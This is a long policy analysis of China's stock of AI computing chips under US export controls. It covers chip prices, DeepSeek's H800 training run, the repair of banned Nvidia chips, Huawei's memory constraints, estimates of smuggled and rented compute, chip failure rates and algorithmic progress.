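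H200 prices are better evidence of scarcity because the same chip sells elsewhere. According to CNA, a seller in mainland China offered an eight-chip H200 server at the end of October 2026 for more than 6 million yuan ($900,000), about three times the price a year earlier. EconoTimes notes that this was a quote, not a confirmed sale. The university's price of about $65,600 per card is firmer evidence, though a purchase of two cards is weak evidence of bulk prices. That price is about two and a half times Epoch AI's central estimate for a new H100 or H200 in 2025.

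Much of the threefold rise in a year probably came from a worldwide shortage, so it is weaker evidence for the ban's effect than it looks. H200 rents also rose 160% between January and October 2026 in the figures that Andreessen Horowitz used, which were not specific to China.

An export ban does not necessarily make chips expensive. In September 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while similar companies in the United States charged about $10. Smuggled chips and underused data centers had left China with plenty of A100 time to rent. The ban limited Chinese companies' further purchases, but it could not raise rents until demand had absorbed the chips already in China.

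By late 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card allowed under export controls, at about $11,400 each. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that they wanted the cards mainly for inference. NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion* notes that Chinese buyers had previously shown little interest in such reduced chips because they considered them expensive for their performance. They changed their minds because computing power was short and they no longer expected Washington to permit better chips soon.

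These companies will spend less than the value of their orders. Nvidia reportedly told partners to expect only 5% to 10% of the quantities they requested, and buyers who foresee rationing have a reason to order more than they need. But even a tenth of the order would cost about $3.5 billion.

Buyers still cared about a chip's age under the ban. CNA's source put the price of a Blackwell server in mainland China at more than 20 million yuan, over three times the quote for an H200 server. If both servers hold eight chips, buyers were paying more per H100e for the newer chips, although the smuggler's risk accounts for some of the difference.

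### DeepSeek's run on H800s

The best-known model trained on chips made for China is DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek developed R1. According to DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for about 57 days, or 2.79 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

The H800's slow links were the main obstacle. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many specialized parts, which sit on different chips. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers to reduce the data crossing the network. It also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, and arranged the work so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time. V3 uses about 37 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion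 tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the chips ran at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is a respectable rate for a large run even on chips with full-speed links.

DeepSeek's run is weak evidence that old chips can replace new ones, because the H800 was less than three years old and had the same arithmetic speed as the H100. The run mostly showed that the 2022 rule had restricted the wrong feature. The A100 is a harder test, but at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, about 5,400 A100s could have performed the same number of operations in 57 days. That is less than 3% of the A100s that ChinaTalk estimates China bought, though their owner would have had to gather them in one place.

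Matching the largest American models would take far more computing power than DeepSeek's V3 did. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is about 150 times that of V3. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in its December 2025 paper on V3.2.

### Repair without the manufacturer

Chips that are costly to replace are worth repairing. In July 2025, Reuters reported that around a dozen small Chinese companies specialized in fixing Nvidia's AI chips, mostly H100s and A100s, both banned from export to China. One company in Shenzhen had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month and had a room for 256 servers where it could test them under data center conditions. A second company repaired up to 200 a month. A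 repair typically cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800).

That is less than 5% of the university's price for a new H200. At the $2.74 an hour that an H100 rented for in October 2026, even the more expensive repair would pay for itself in about six weeks of continuous use, so an owner would order it even if half of all repairs failed.

Together the two companies could fix about 8,400 chips a year. If 5% of chips break each year, that would be enough to repair every failure in a fleet of 168,000. Reuters put the life of a heavily used GPU at two to five years, and reported that chips that had run day and night for years were failing more often. But repairers see only broken chips, so they probably underestimate how long chips last.

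An owner without a warranty cannot send a dead module back to Nvidia for a new one. It needs parts, and the likeliest source is another broken chip. The annual loss is then

share lost = share that break × (1 − share repaired).

If every repair uses up one other broken chip, repairers can save at most half of the chips that break. With 5% breaking each year, 88% of the fleet would still work after five years, compared with 77% without repairs. An owner with a warranty could stay near 100% until the warranty expired. Losing the manufacturer's support would therefore leave an owner with about an eighth fewer working chips after five years, as long as it can find a competent repairer. Faults inside the stacked memory would lower the share that repairers can save, because that memory is hard to replace.

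Software support can end more abruptly. Nvidia dropped the Volta generation from its CUDA software in 2025, about eight years after the first Volta chips. Older CUDA versions still run on those chips, but owners who want to use new models on them will eventually have to adapt the code themselves. If Nvidia treats Ampere the same way, the A100 will lose support around 2028. Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support makes no technical or economic sense, but the repair companies' orders suggest that their customers find it worthwhile.

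### Huawei's chips and the price of electricity

Chinese companies would have no reason to pay so much for an old A100 if Huawei could supply plenty of good chips. Huawei's published roadmap includes little improvement before late 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that both versions of the Ascend 950, planned for 2026, have a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the earlier 910C. Huawei's first chip to surpass the H200 is the Ascend 960, due in the last quarter of 2027.

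High-bandwidth memory limits China's production of AI chips more than processor silicon does. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million pieces of AI processor silicon in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked the memory for more. IFP expected China to make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 215,000 H100e. The H200s in Hong Kong would provide nearly three times as much compute.

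The same shortage of stacked memory makes the H20 more valuable than its arithmetic speed alone would. ChinaTalk counts roughly 1.5 million H20s, which at 96 gigabytes each contain about 144 million gigabytes of this memory. That is four times what those 275,000 Ascends would need, so under IFP's forecast, China would need about four years to produce as much itself at its 2026 rate.

Both forecasts date from late 2025, and Huawei may have done better since. The Indian Express reports that Huawei has gained market share, though Chinese chipmakers still struggle to match leading American products. But because Nvidia has nearly left the market, Huawei could gain share without producing many more chips. Chinese companies would probably not have tried to buy millions of workstation cards if domestic chips had been plentiful.

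Electricity does little to reduce the value of old chips in China. Including its share of the server and networking, an A100 uses about 926 watts, which costs 7 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The computing it does in that hour would be worth about 86 cents at the October rental price for an H100. China also has few newer chips that need the power, and several times the generating capacity of the United States. Huawei's large systems are no more power-efficient, since IFP finds that Nvidia's best Blackwell servers do 2.5 times as much work per watt.

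### The dispute over selling older chips

Nvidia argues that sales of older chips keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Huang said in April 2026 that giving up the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, said in January that controlled H200 sales would strengthen America's "technology ecosystem". Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped to slow China's push for self-sufficiency by selling it the H200 while holding back Blackwell and Rubin.

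The strongest evidence on this side is that, by Huang's account, Nvidia went from a near monopoly in Chinese AI data centers to almost nothing after sales stopped. Developers who have to use Huawei's chips also improve the software for them, and once they have rewritten their programs, they may not return to Nvidia.

Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations and IFP reply that supply, not demand, limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, each H200 sold to China adds to the country's computing power instead of replacing an Ascend. The Council calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. IFP adds that making older chips uses factory capacity and memory that could go into newer ones for American customers. Nvidia's warning that it could fill only a fraction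 of the RTX PRO 5500 orders lends this some support, since the company reportedly plans to devote much of its manufacturing capacity to Rubin.

The three-million scenario never came close to happening, because Beijing refused most of the chips. Both groups had underestimated that possibility. The Council on Foreign Relations called China's rejection of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and IFP expected such restrictions to be short-lived or to shrink. A year later, Beijing was still holding back large imports, even though Washington had offered a much better chip and Chinese companies were desperate for computing power. Bargaining alone does not explain that well. Chinese officials seem to believe, as Huang does, that imported chips would weaken the domestic industry.

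That belief supports Nvidia's premise but undermines the policy Nvidia favors. If Beijing limits imports whenever they threaten Huawei, Huawei keeps its customers whatever Washington allows, and the chips that get through are the ones China needs most. The technology publication The Information reported in July, according to CNA, that Chinese officials were prepared to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training, and wanted companies to favor domestic processors for inference. American sales on those terms would give China scarce training capacity without taking much business from Chinese chipmakers.

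The analysts have the better case for the next few years, but their argument depends on China's shortage of memory and factory equipment and would weaken if China overcame it. Nvidia's argument concerns a longer period, and the evidence so far is not enough to settle it. Chips already in China also achieve part of what Nvidia wants from new sales, because owners who repair their A100s keep using American software for as long as the chips last.

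Trump has since suggested basing export permission on a chip's age. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he said in November 2026 that the United States could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks* reports that China's foreign ministry would not say whether it wanted to buy such chips and referred to its existing criticism of the controls. By 2028 or 2029, Blackwell will be outdated in the United States, but not necessarily in China. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Huawei's Ascend 960 to become widely available only in 2028. That chip is supposed to surpass the H200, but a Blackwell B300 has more than twice the H200's arithmetic speed.

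## Estimates of the American and Chinese stocks

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to about 14%. They differ mostly because analysts count different chips as Chinese. Differences in how analysts treat old chips explain almost none of the spread.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts the world's chips by location. Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. In its earlier count by owner, Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025.

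The newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates of the Chinese stock in spring 2026. Aqib Zakaria added up chips from every source, while Nick Corvino worked backward from the computing that Chinese AI services need. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the 20 million that the leading designers had sold. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the Chinese government's figure for the end of 2025 as 1.59 million PFLOPS, or 1,590 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s).

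| Estimate | Date | Method | Result | What it includes | Dead or retired chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by location | October 2026 | Customs records and domestic production | US 72%, China about 10% | Chips sold since 2022, wherever they ended up | Not subtracted |
| Epoch AI, by owner | End of 2025 | Chip sales split among customers | China just over 5% | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips; no smuggled or rented ones | Not subtracted |
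| ChinaTalk, supply | Spring 2026 | Sum of chips from each source | 2.8 million H100e (1.8–4.8 million) | Legal imports, smuggled, domestic and rented chips | Not subtracted |
| ChinaTalk, demand | Spring 2026 | Workloads divided by share of chips in use | 2.8 million H100e (1.9–5.6 million) | Every chip bought, idle or not | Hidden among the idle chips |
| Chinese government | End of 2025 | Official statistics | 1,590 EFLOPS, about 1.6 million H100e | AI computing power inside China | Unclear |

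Analysts can also list clusters one by one, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) did for more than 500 systems. This works badly for China, where operators disclose little. Federal Reserve (2026) charts based on Epoch AI's cluster data carry a warning that the Chinese numbers cover only verified systems and are lower bounds.

### How 5%, 10% and 14% fit together

Zakaria's count has four parts.

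| Source of chips | H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2,845,000 | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

Excluding the rented chips leaves 1.82 million H100e, or 9% of the world total, close to Epoch AI's 10% by location. Excluding the smuggled chips as well leaves 1.37 million, or 7%. Epoch AI's count by owner also omits Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and the other Chinese chipmakers smaller than Huawei. Excluding their 204,000 H100e lowers the share to just under 6%. The three estimates therefore differ little on the chips they have in common, but this is not independent confirmation, because Zakaria took many of his numbers from Epoch AI.

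Applying the 72% share to the same 20 million H100e gives an American stock of about 14 million at the end of 2025. The same share of the roughly 43 million H100e sold by late 2026 would be about 31 million, compared with 4.3 million for China. The American figures describe chips on American soil, but American companies own more than that, since the five largest cloud and internet companies alone held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, some of it abroad.

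Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, is Malaysian by location, American by owner and Chinese by user. A comparison of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million with an American total by owner therefore counts such clusters on both sides.

### The number format of the official figure

高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, states that the 1,590 EFLOPS figure is measured in FP16. An H100 performs 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, so the official stock equals about 1.61 million H100e. This is surprisingly close to Zakaria's total for chips inside China, at 12% below it.

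Earlier official figures are much harder to use. Fujian government (2025) material cites the industry ministry for a total of 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, including 90 for AI computing. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives the 280 in FP32. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reported 788 EFLOPS of AI computing for mid-2025. China cannot have multiplied its AI capacity almost ninefold in half a year, so officials most likely changed the format. That could explain the jump, since ordinary FP32 arithmetic is 16 times slower than FP16 on an A100. 谷 reports that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's AI computing at 725 EFLOPS in 2024, eight times the official 90.

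The rise from 788 to 1,590 EFLOPS in the second half of 2025 is also suspicious. If both figures are in FP16, China added about 810,000 H100e in six months, nearly as much as Zakaria attributes to all domestic chips ever sold, and it did so after the H20 ban. Operators may have switched on chips they bought earlier, or officials may have started counting more sites. IDC and Inspur had forecast only 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the next official figure, for the end of March. The official totals look plausible, but their growth rate is not a reliable guide to how fast China is adding chips.

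### Smuggled chips

In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips totaled 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate draws on evidence from both ends of the trade. On the export side, Epoch AI counted almost 300,000 H100e of chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing. Two cases account for most of that count. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites.

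Some of those chips may never have reached China, while many smugglers go undetected. Epoch AI assumed, by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators had found about a quarter of the trade, with a range of 10% to 80%, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e. It estimated imports by multiplying the number of sellers in China's gray market by their likely sales, which gave 700,000 H100e. The combined median is nearer the higher figure because Epoch AI averaged the two simulations, both of which have a long tail of very large values.

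Epoch AI and Zakaria differ less on the number of smuggled chips than on their type. Epoch AI estimates 466,000 chips and Zakaria 378,000, but Epoch AI assumes that far more of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. Zakaria also treated the Center for a New American Security's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 as 140,000 H100e. About a third of those chips were A100s in the Center's model, so the correct figure is nearer 103,000 H100e.

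Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Not every unrecorded server held AI chips, but Malaysia is only one route. The discrepancy makes a total below 200,000 H100e hard to believe, but it does little to limit how high the total could be.

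A single new case can change these estimates substantially. News of the Supermicro indictment alone raised Zakaria's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Using Epoch AI's median instead of his would raise China's total from 2.85 million to 3.05 million.

### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest part of Zakaria's total and the part he trusts least. He listed known projects by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, added a range for data centers elsewhere based on tender documents and other reports, and applied a multiplier to account for unreported arrangements. He asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing serves Chinese companies, and none would tell him.

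The Institute for Progress has since published a similar figure. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the institute estimated in October 2026 that China could use 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million through foreign clouds, and that the rented part would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast predates the American rule of November 2026 on remote access, which could make it far too high.

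Whether to include rented chips depends on the question. They can serve users or train models while the contract lasts, so they matter for what Chinese companies can do this year. But a foreign government can cut off access at short notice, and a Chinese company cannot repair the chips or keep them running after the lease ends. For estimating how long China's stock would last without new supplies, 1.82 million H100e is a better starting point than 2.85 million.

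### Idle chips and the demand-side estimate

Corvino's estimate is meant to check Zakaria's, but it depends heavily on one guess. He estimates that Chinese inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. If deployed chips are busy 55% of the time, serving this demand takes 431,000 H100e. Training takes another 128,000, assuming training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization. This gives a minimum of about 558,000 H100e. He then divides by 20%, his central guess for the share of all the chips China has bought that are in use at a given moment, which gives 2.8 million.

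This last step seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes idle hours, since only about 271,000 H100e would be working on average (237,000 on inference and 34,000 on training). If 20% of all chips are working, the total is 271,000 ÷ 0.20, or about 1.4 million, half of what Corvino reports. His range of 10% to 30% gives a total between 0.9 and 2.7 million. His calculation works if the 20% is instead the share of chips in active clusters, but then four out of five chips would be in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation, which seems too many. The close match between the two ChinaTalk totals is probably a coincidence.

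Some Chinese data centers sit idle. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), from the state research institute CAICT, finds that utilization varies widely, especially at sites built by local governments or state-owned companies. Yet Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand even within China (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

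The two statements can both be true. CAICT notes that training a large model from scratch requires a cluster of 10,000 or more chips, so a company that needs one gains little from a few hundred unused chips in a provincial data center. Demand also grew between the two statements. Under either explanation, idle chips remain part of the stock, and their owners could use at least some of them.

### Discounting China's stock by age

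The Nvidia chips that China bought legally are the oldest large group in Zakaria's count. The A100s come to 62,000 H100e, the A800s to 38,000, the H800s to 116,000 and the H20s to 224,000. Together they make up about 441,000 H100e, a little under a sixth of China's total of 2.85 million. If half of the A100s had failed, China would have lost 31,000 H100e, or 1.1% of its total.

The table applies the 1% to 5% annual losses estimated earlier from fleet data to the whole count. The ages are rough averages based on when each chip was on sale.

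| Group | Average age at end of 2025 (years) | Acquired (H100e) | Left at 1% a year | Left at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, AMD MI250X | 4 | 63,000 | 60,000 | 51,000 |
| A800, H800 | 2.5 | 155,000 | 151,000 | 136,000 |
| H20, AMD MI308X | 1 | 245,000 | 243,000 | 233,000 |
| Smuggled | 1 | 452,000 | 447,000 | 429,000 |
| Domestic | 1 | 904,000 | 895,000 | 859,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1 | 1,026,000 | 1,016,000 | 975,000 |
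| Total | | 2,845,000 | 2,812,000 | 2,683,000 |

The age-adjusted total is therefore 2.7 to 2.8 million H100e, or 1.7 to 1.8 million without rented chips. Epoch AI's bell curve of chip lifetimes, with a mean of five years, also gives 2.8 million. Even a mean of three years, which fleet data contradict, would remove only about 12%. Smuggled and domestic chips could fail faster, since buyers of smuggled chips have no warranty and nobody has published failure rates for a large Ascend fleet. But these chips are also young, and if they failed at 10% a year instead of 5%, the total would fall by another 68,000 H100e.

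Failures reduce the American stock as well. A failure rate of 5% a year would have removed about 4% of the chips sold worldwide since 2022, most of which are in the United States, and about 6% of those in China, so the American lead of roughly 7 to 1 would grow by about 2%.

If rented capacity is excluded, the old chips matter somewhat more. The legally bought Nvidia chips make up 24% of the stock instead of 15%, and losing half of the A100s reduces the stock by 1.7%. New purchases make the old chips matter less. If the Institute for Progress's estimate of 4.6 million H100e is right, the legally bought Nvidia chips made up less than a tenth of the total by October 2026, even if none of them had failed.

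### The same stock by memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth can matter more than arithmetic speed for generating text, and weighting chips by bandwidth raises the H20's weight from 0.15 to 1.19. The next table counts the chips inside China again using bandwidth. An Ascend 910B is assumed to have half the bandwidth of a 910C, because the 910C contains two pieces of silicon similar to the 910B's. Smuggled and minor chips keep roughly the values they had under arithmetic speed.

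| Chips inside China | By arithmetic (H100e) | By bandwidth (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 224,000 | 1,786,000 |
| A100, A800, H800 | 217,000 | 307,000 |
| Ascend 910B and 910C | 701,000 | 908,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | about 450,000 |
| Other AMD and Chinese chips | 226,000 | about 226,000 |
| Total | 1.82 million | about 3.7 million |

Measured by bandwidth, China's stock doubles, and H20s make up nearly half of the total. The American stock also grows, mainly because of H200s and some of Google's TPUs, but no major chip in it gains eightfold as the H20 does. China is therefore better placed to serve models than to train them. However, the 3.7 million figure is close to a ceiling, as is the bandwidth count for the H20s alone.

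Counting by bandwidth also changes which failures matter. Losing half of the A100s would reduce China's stock by 59,000 H100 equivalents, but losing 5% of the H20s would reduce it by 89,000. Most H20s are one or two years old, so how long China's text-generating capacity lasts depends mainly on how many of them still work toward the end of the decade.

### Domestic chips and the Horinger data center

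Huawei's chips make up more than three-quarters of the domestic total, and H100e is calculated from their rated speed without adjustment. The rating seems sound, because SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gives 300 PFLOPS of dense 16-bit computing for a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, or 781 TFLOP/s per chip, close to the value Zakaria uses.

The Ascend 910C's useful output is lower than its specifications imply. DeepSeek's researchers measured it at 60% of an H100's performance, so the 650,000 chips would equal 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* rates the 910C slightly below the H20 for training. That would put it at less than a fifth of its specified speed and reduce the 650,000 chips to under 100,000 H100e.

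Software could explain part of such a gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. But a fivefold shortfall is hard to reconcile with the 60% figure. The fivefold figure may reflect the experience of developers who tried long training runs on immature software, which engineers can improve for chips already installed.

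Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, held 81,000 H100e in August 2026 and drew 170 megawatts for computing. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used that to infer the power supply. Four buildings, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, have dense enough cooling for AI, and three were running. The local substation can deliver 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230, so the power estimate is about right.

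The chip estimate is less independent because Epoch AI inferred about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs from Huawei's sales and the usual delay before installation. It therefore cannot be used to confirm the sales figures, only to check whether they are plausible. The Horinger campus would hold the equivalent of a sixth of the 910Cs in Zakaria's count, which fits a company with several large sites and many smaller customers, and also fits the government's claim of 42 clusters with at least 10,000 chips each.

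Horinger also shows how far chips in use can lag behind chips sold. Building 4 was nearly complete in February 2025 but began operating only around May 2026. At the end of 2025, the date of the official total, the campus ran 19,000 H100e, less than a quarter of what it had eight months later. Epoch AI counts only 76% of each building's capacity because that is the reported share of racks in the area that hold equipment. If the racks were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e.

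The site needs about 2,100 watts per H100e, compared with roughly 830 for Nvidia's GB200 systems. Its oldest AI building has been running for less than two years, so wear will not reduce the site's output much for several years. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, but this depends on Huawei getting enough memory for its next chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory.

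### Which uncertainty is largest

The table shows how far each uncertainty could move the total of 2.85 million H100e if everything else stayed the same.

| Uncertainty | Range | Change in total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1% to 5% a year | −33,000 to −162,000 |
| Output of domestic chips | 910C at 60% of an H100, others in proportion | −200,000 |
| Number and rating of domestic chips | 560,000 to 1.1 million | −344,000 to +196,000 |
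| Rented chips | 600,000 to 1.8 million | −426,000 to +774,000 |
| Smuggled chips, Epoch AI range | 290,000 to 1.6 million | −162,000 to +1,148,000 |
| Idle chips | 10% to 30% of chips working | None |

Smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty about the chips inside China, and it could raise the total by much more than it could lower it. When the estimate covers all the compute Chinese companies can use, rented capacity adds about as much uncertainty. Its range is slightly narrower, but an analyst must also decide whether to count it at all, and excluding it cuts the total by more than a third.

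Idle capacity is the largest uncertainty in estimating how much computing China actually performs. Raising the share of chips in use from 10% to 30% would triple the output of the same stock, while five years of failures at 5% a year, the highest likely rate, would reduce output by less than a quarter. Failure is also the smallest of the factors that change the size of the stock. Even at 10% a year, twice the highest likely rate, it would remove only about 320,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of the width of the range for either smuggled or rented chips.

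## Absolute capability and relative standing

By the end of 2025, failures had removed at most about 6% of China's AI computing power. China's share of the world total could fall by more than that in one month without a single chip failing, if China stopped buying while everyone else continued. The two can diverge because a share also depends on what others own:

share = own stock ÷ world stock

growth of share = growth of own stock − growth of world stock.

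The second formula is exact only for growth rates in natural logarithms. With ordinary percentages, if a country bought nothing while the world's stock grew 2.6-fold, or by 160%, the formula would give an impossible loss of 160% of the country's share. With logarithms, the log of its share changes by 0 − 0.96, which leaves the country with 38% of its original share.

Chips inside China totaled 1.82 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 9.1% of the world total. If China bought no chips for a year while the world total grew 2.6-fold, its share would fall to 3.5%, or to 3.3% if 5% of its chips also failed. Nearly all of the decline would come from other countries' purchases, which don't reduce what China's chips can do. The stock itself shrinks only when chips fail, owners retire them, or the software and parts that keep them running become unavailable. A company that rents chips can also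 lose access to them.

### A GPT-4-sized training run on A100s

Running 25,000 A100s at 35% of their peak speed for 90 days (7.78 million seconds) gives

25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.78 × 10⁶ = 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is also 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The result doesn't depend on the date, so the same A100s could repeat the run in 2029 if they still worked. If 5% of them failed each year for five years, the remaining 19,300 would need 116 days instead of 90.

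It would take about 590,000 A100s running for 90 days to match the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train xAI's Grok 4. That is three times as many A100s as ChinaTalk estimates China bought. The next table shows how long 25,000 A100s would take to match the training compute of several models. Its scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Released | Training computation (FLOP) | ECI score | Time on 25,000 A100s |
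|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 | 89 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 | 17 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 | 4.1 years |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | 5.8 years |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | 280 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 | 18 days |

Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, outscored GPT-4 by 19 points with a fifth of the computation. Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much computation as DeepSeek-R1 and scored about the same. Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The table also leaves out the computing power developers need for experiments. Even so, a fleet that could train GPT-4 in 2023 could do enough arithmetic to train a much better model in 2025.

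### Better methods on the same chips

Algorithmic progress is the reduction in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) collects several measurements. In image recognition, the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, fell by 97.7% by 2019, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. A later analysis that ran to 2022 found that requirements halved every nine months, a gain of 2.5-fold a year. In language, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 two years later for a tenth of the price, a gain of 3.2-fold a year, though cheaper chips account for part of that.

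The table above gives a more recent check. DeepSeek-R1, released 22 months after GPT-4, used about a fifth as much computation, which implies progress of at least 2.4-fold a year, and more if we account for its higher score. But the gap between Grok 3 and R1 shows how much two developers can differ at the same time, so a rate estimated from only two models is unreliable.

Even at the low end of the range of 1.7- to 3.2-fold a year, gains from better methods far outweigh losses from chip failures. After three years, a fleet that lost 5% of its chips annually would perform 14% fewer operations, but better methods would make each operation worth 5 to 33 times as much.

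An owner gets this benefit only by learning the methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Some methods also depend on number formats that older chips lack.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe the path from money to performance in two steps:

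performance = fₐ(fₕ(investment)).

Here fₕ converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while fₐ converts operations into performance and improves with better methods. As both improve, reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

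In their example, a large investor is the first to train a model with some new capability. A mid-sized company can afford to train one a little later, and eventually an individual can. By then the large investor has trained a better model, so capabilities spread while the leader stays ahead.

The leader may not gain more from the same advance. If performance rises with the logarithm of computing power, a method that doubles everyone's efficiency adds the same number of points to every developer's score, so the gap stays the same. Leaders pull further ahead if they also increase their spending, as OpenAI did between GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train, and GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million. They can also keep their methods secret, or sell something that, for a while, only their model can do. But followers catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading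 handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader has almost nothing left to gain.

An owner who can't buy new chips benefits from better methods but not from cheaper hardware. Suppose the leaders' computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and methods also improve 2.5-fold. The leaders' effective computing power then grows 6.25-fold a year, while that of an owner with a fixed stock grows only 2.5-fold. The owner needs two years to make the progress that leaders make in one, so it falls six months further behind every year, although its models keep improving. If 5% of its chips fail annually, it falls behind by about ten more days each year.

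### When rank matters and when level does

Relative standing matters most in direct contests. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster trader can take the whole profit. In cybersecurity, a defender with the better model can find and fix weaknesses before an attacker exploits them. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, also points out that in a war, a country would be better off with a million Blackwell GPUs than with only older Hoppers, because it could run more copies of its models and run them faster.

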